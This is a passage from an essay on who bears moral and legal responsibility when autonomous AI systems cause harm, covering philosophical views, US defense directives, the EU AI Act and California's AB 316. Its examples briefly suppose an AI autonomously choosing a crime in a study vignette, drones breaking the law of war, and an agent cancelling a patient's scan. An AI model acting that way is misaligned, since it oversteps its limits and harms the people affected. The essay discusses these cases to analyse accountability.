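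The results give Wasserziehr some support. People blamed the AI more than the user when it chose the crime, and describing its parts separately seemed to reduce the user's blame further. But the story had told them that the AI decided "autonomously", so it is not surprising that they believed it. The results also show little sign that an autonomous AI protects its developer. People rated the company's role and blame about the same whether the AI followed a criminal order or thought of the crime itself, though the company's own conduct also differed between the two stories.

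### Agents that are not to blame

In 2004 Floridi and Sanders, whose definition of agency requires no mental states, argued that a machine can be the source of a good or bad action without being responsible for it. They compared such machines to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds someone under the snow has done something good, even if it has no concept of duty. If a program does something bad, people can modify, isolate or delete it, and none of this has to be a punishment.

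Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, is less willing to call machines moral agents. She argued in 2006 that a computer system has no intentions of its own, but that it isn't morally neutral because it carries its designers' intentions into the world. With Thomas Powers, she later compared computers to people who act on someone else's behalf, such as lawyers. She thinks we should always judge the system together with its designers and users.

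They disagree about what to call the machine, but neither view excuses the people around it. Sparrow, by contrast, assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is doubtful even for human agents. If a delivery driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, he is responsible, and his employer will usually have to pay as well. Soldiers are agents in every sense, yet under international criminal law their commander can be guilty of crimes they committed if he should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to stop them.

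Denying that something is an agent also doesn't guarantee that anyone is responsible for what it does. The remote-controlled vehicle on Mars was clearly a tool, yet nobody was to blame when it fell into the hole. To hold people responsible for machines, Calderonio therefore doesn't need to prove that machines never act, and proving it would not be enough.

### What the law asks

Legal definitions of autonomy mostly concern what a system does after someone has started it. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated", can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A bill before the US Congress, S. 4697, also uses "once activated". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive's original 2012 version said "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but still defines an operator as a person.

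Waser (2013) complained that the directive did not distinguish operational autonomy from having intentions of one's own. That distinction matters to philosophers, but the directive does not need it because it assigns the duties to people. According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

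It can still be hard to tell how much of a machine's behavior a person's decision covers. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt for them one by one and break the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible, even though he approved the launch.

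In mid-2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the 2023 wording may not last. Military practice may change too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance approved in April 2026 looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The guidance cites the speed of future warfare as one reason, as Sparrow had predicted. A Pentagon official said a human is always involved in critical decisions. If that changed, someone would still have to deploy the system, but each attack might start without a separate human decision.

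The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", meaning some degree of independence from human involvement, regardless of whether a system's objectives are its own. It places duties on people and organisations, chiefly the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it. Other laws mainly govern compensation. A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. If it was, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it was not at fault, which would close part of Matthias's gap without blaming anyone.

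California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the excuse that worries Wasserziehr. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The court does not have to decide whether the AI was an agent, because the answer would not help the defendant.

Under AB 316, defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, what they could have foreseen and who else was at fault, so the law does not make whoever started the machine liable for everything that follows. If the patient whose scan was cancelled sued the hospital in California, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that the developer had known about the problem and failed to warn the hospital.
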